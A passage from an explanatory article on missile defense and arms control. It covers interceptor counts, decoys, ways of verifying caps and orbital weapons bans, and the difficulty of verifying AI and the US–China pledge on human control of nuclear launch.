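This limit weakens when one interceptor carries several kill vehicles, as the Next Generation Interceptor will. If each carried five, the rival would need 510 warheads against perfect software. Defense Secretary Robert Gates canceled an earlier version of the technology in 2009, saying it suited a threat from China or Russia more complex than any Iran or North Korea could pose. The Pentagon revived it in 2015.

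### The case that defenses calm things down

Supporters of missile defense argue that it can make missiles less attractive to own. A small state with a single ICBM can threaten an undefended American city, but against a defense it needs a dozen warheads or good decoys to be sure that at least one warhead will face no interceptor. Even Baklitskiy and colleagues, who want limits on defenses, accept that the United States has reason to deny North Korean missiles a "free ride".

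The same paper shows how a small state might get around this cheaply. If one missile carries a warhead and three decoys that US sensors can't tell apart, the defense might fire four interceptors, miss with all of them, and fire 12 more. That would use 16 of the 44 interceptors, costing $1.04 billion. North Korea first tested an ICBM in 2017, 13 years after the first American interceptors went on duty, and shows no sign of slowing down. The interceptors may still have made a small attack less tempting, but nobody can observe that effect.

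The argument that better defenses discourage countries from building missiles applies least to Russia and China, which can afford to build more and whose arsenals matter most for an arms race.

### Which limits could anyone check?

**Caps on interceptors.** A cap is easiest to verify when the interceptors sit in silos, because satellites can count the silos. The ABM Treaty's radar rule also worked eventually. In 1983 the United States accused the Soviets of building a forbidden radar at Krasnoyarsk, and they admitted the violation in 1989 and tore it down.

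Interceptors on ships are harder to count because the Navy can put SM-3s in the same launchers that hold cruise missiles, and an outside observer can't tell which missile is inside. A cap would also need to cover kill vehicles. Inspectors under New START counted the warheads on selected missiles, and a similar inspection could count the kill vehicles on an interceptor.

An older approach limits the performance of defenses. In 1997 American and Russian negotiators agreed to exempt regional defenses from the ABM Treaty if their interceptors flew no faster than 3 km per second and were never tested against targets that flew faster than 5 km per second or had a range above 3,500 km. Radars can check compliance with these limits during a test. The same limits would now restrict the newest SM-3, and the Pentagon's 2019 missile defense review rejected any limit on defenses against rogue states.

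**Limits on weapons in orbit.** A ban on large constellations of interceptors would be practical to verify, because nobody can hide thousands of satellites. Verifying a ban on all orbital weapons would be impractical, because a country can conceal a satellite's purpose. Reuters reported that Chinese state media described Shiyan-33 as a satellite for studying the space environment, and the United States kept its own weapons in orbit secret until this September. A ban on test interceptions would be partly verifiable. American officials knew about China's October test, and the tracking company LeoLabs recorded the satellite's changes in altitude, but Reuters could not establish whether the projectile hit.

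**Notification and data exchange.** In 2013 the United States reportedly offered to exchange interceptor and radar numbers with Russia every year, along with projections for the next ten years. Russia did not accept. In 2011 the head of the Missile Defense Agency suggested that Russian experts could observe SM-3 tests with their own instruments. Each country could use satellites to check much of the other's data on fixed sites, and would eventually find out if a ten-year forecast was false. Launch notices would also make an automated boost-phase defense less likely to fire at a peaceful rocket. In 1998 the two countries agreed to share launch warnings at a joint center, but they never opened it.

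None of the three kinds of limit constrains software. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements. Inspectors enforcing a 1987 treaty, for example, used neutron detectors to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. No comparable instrument can establish what a neural network will do, and the network's owner could replace it after the inspectors left. AI also changes faster than diplomats negotiate. Fujimoto and Benz therefore think formal limits may be premature and favor confidence-building measures, which reduce suspicion through openness.

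**Human control of nuclear launch.** In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nobody can verify this, because the rule applies inside each country's most secret network. The agreement may hold anyway, since leaders seldom want to hand that decision to a machine and give up little by keeping their word. Perry World House thinks the overlap of AI and nuclear weapons may offer more room for agreement than either subject alone. But the pledge doesn't limit the number of interceptors or missiles, and a state that feared a disarming strike would have a reason to break it in secret.
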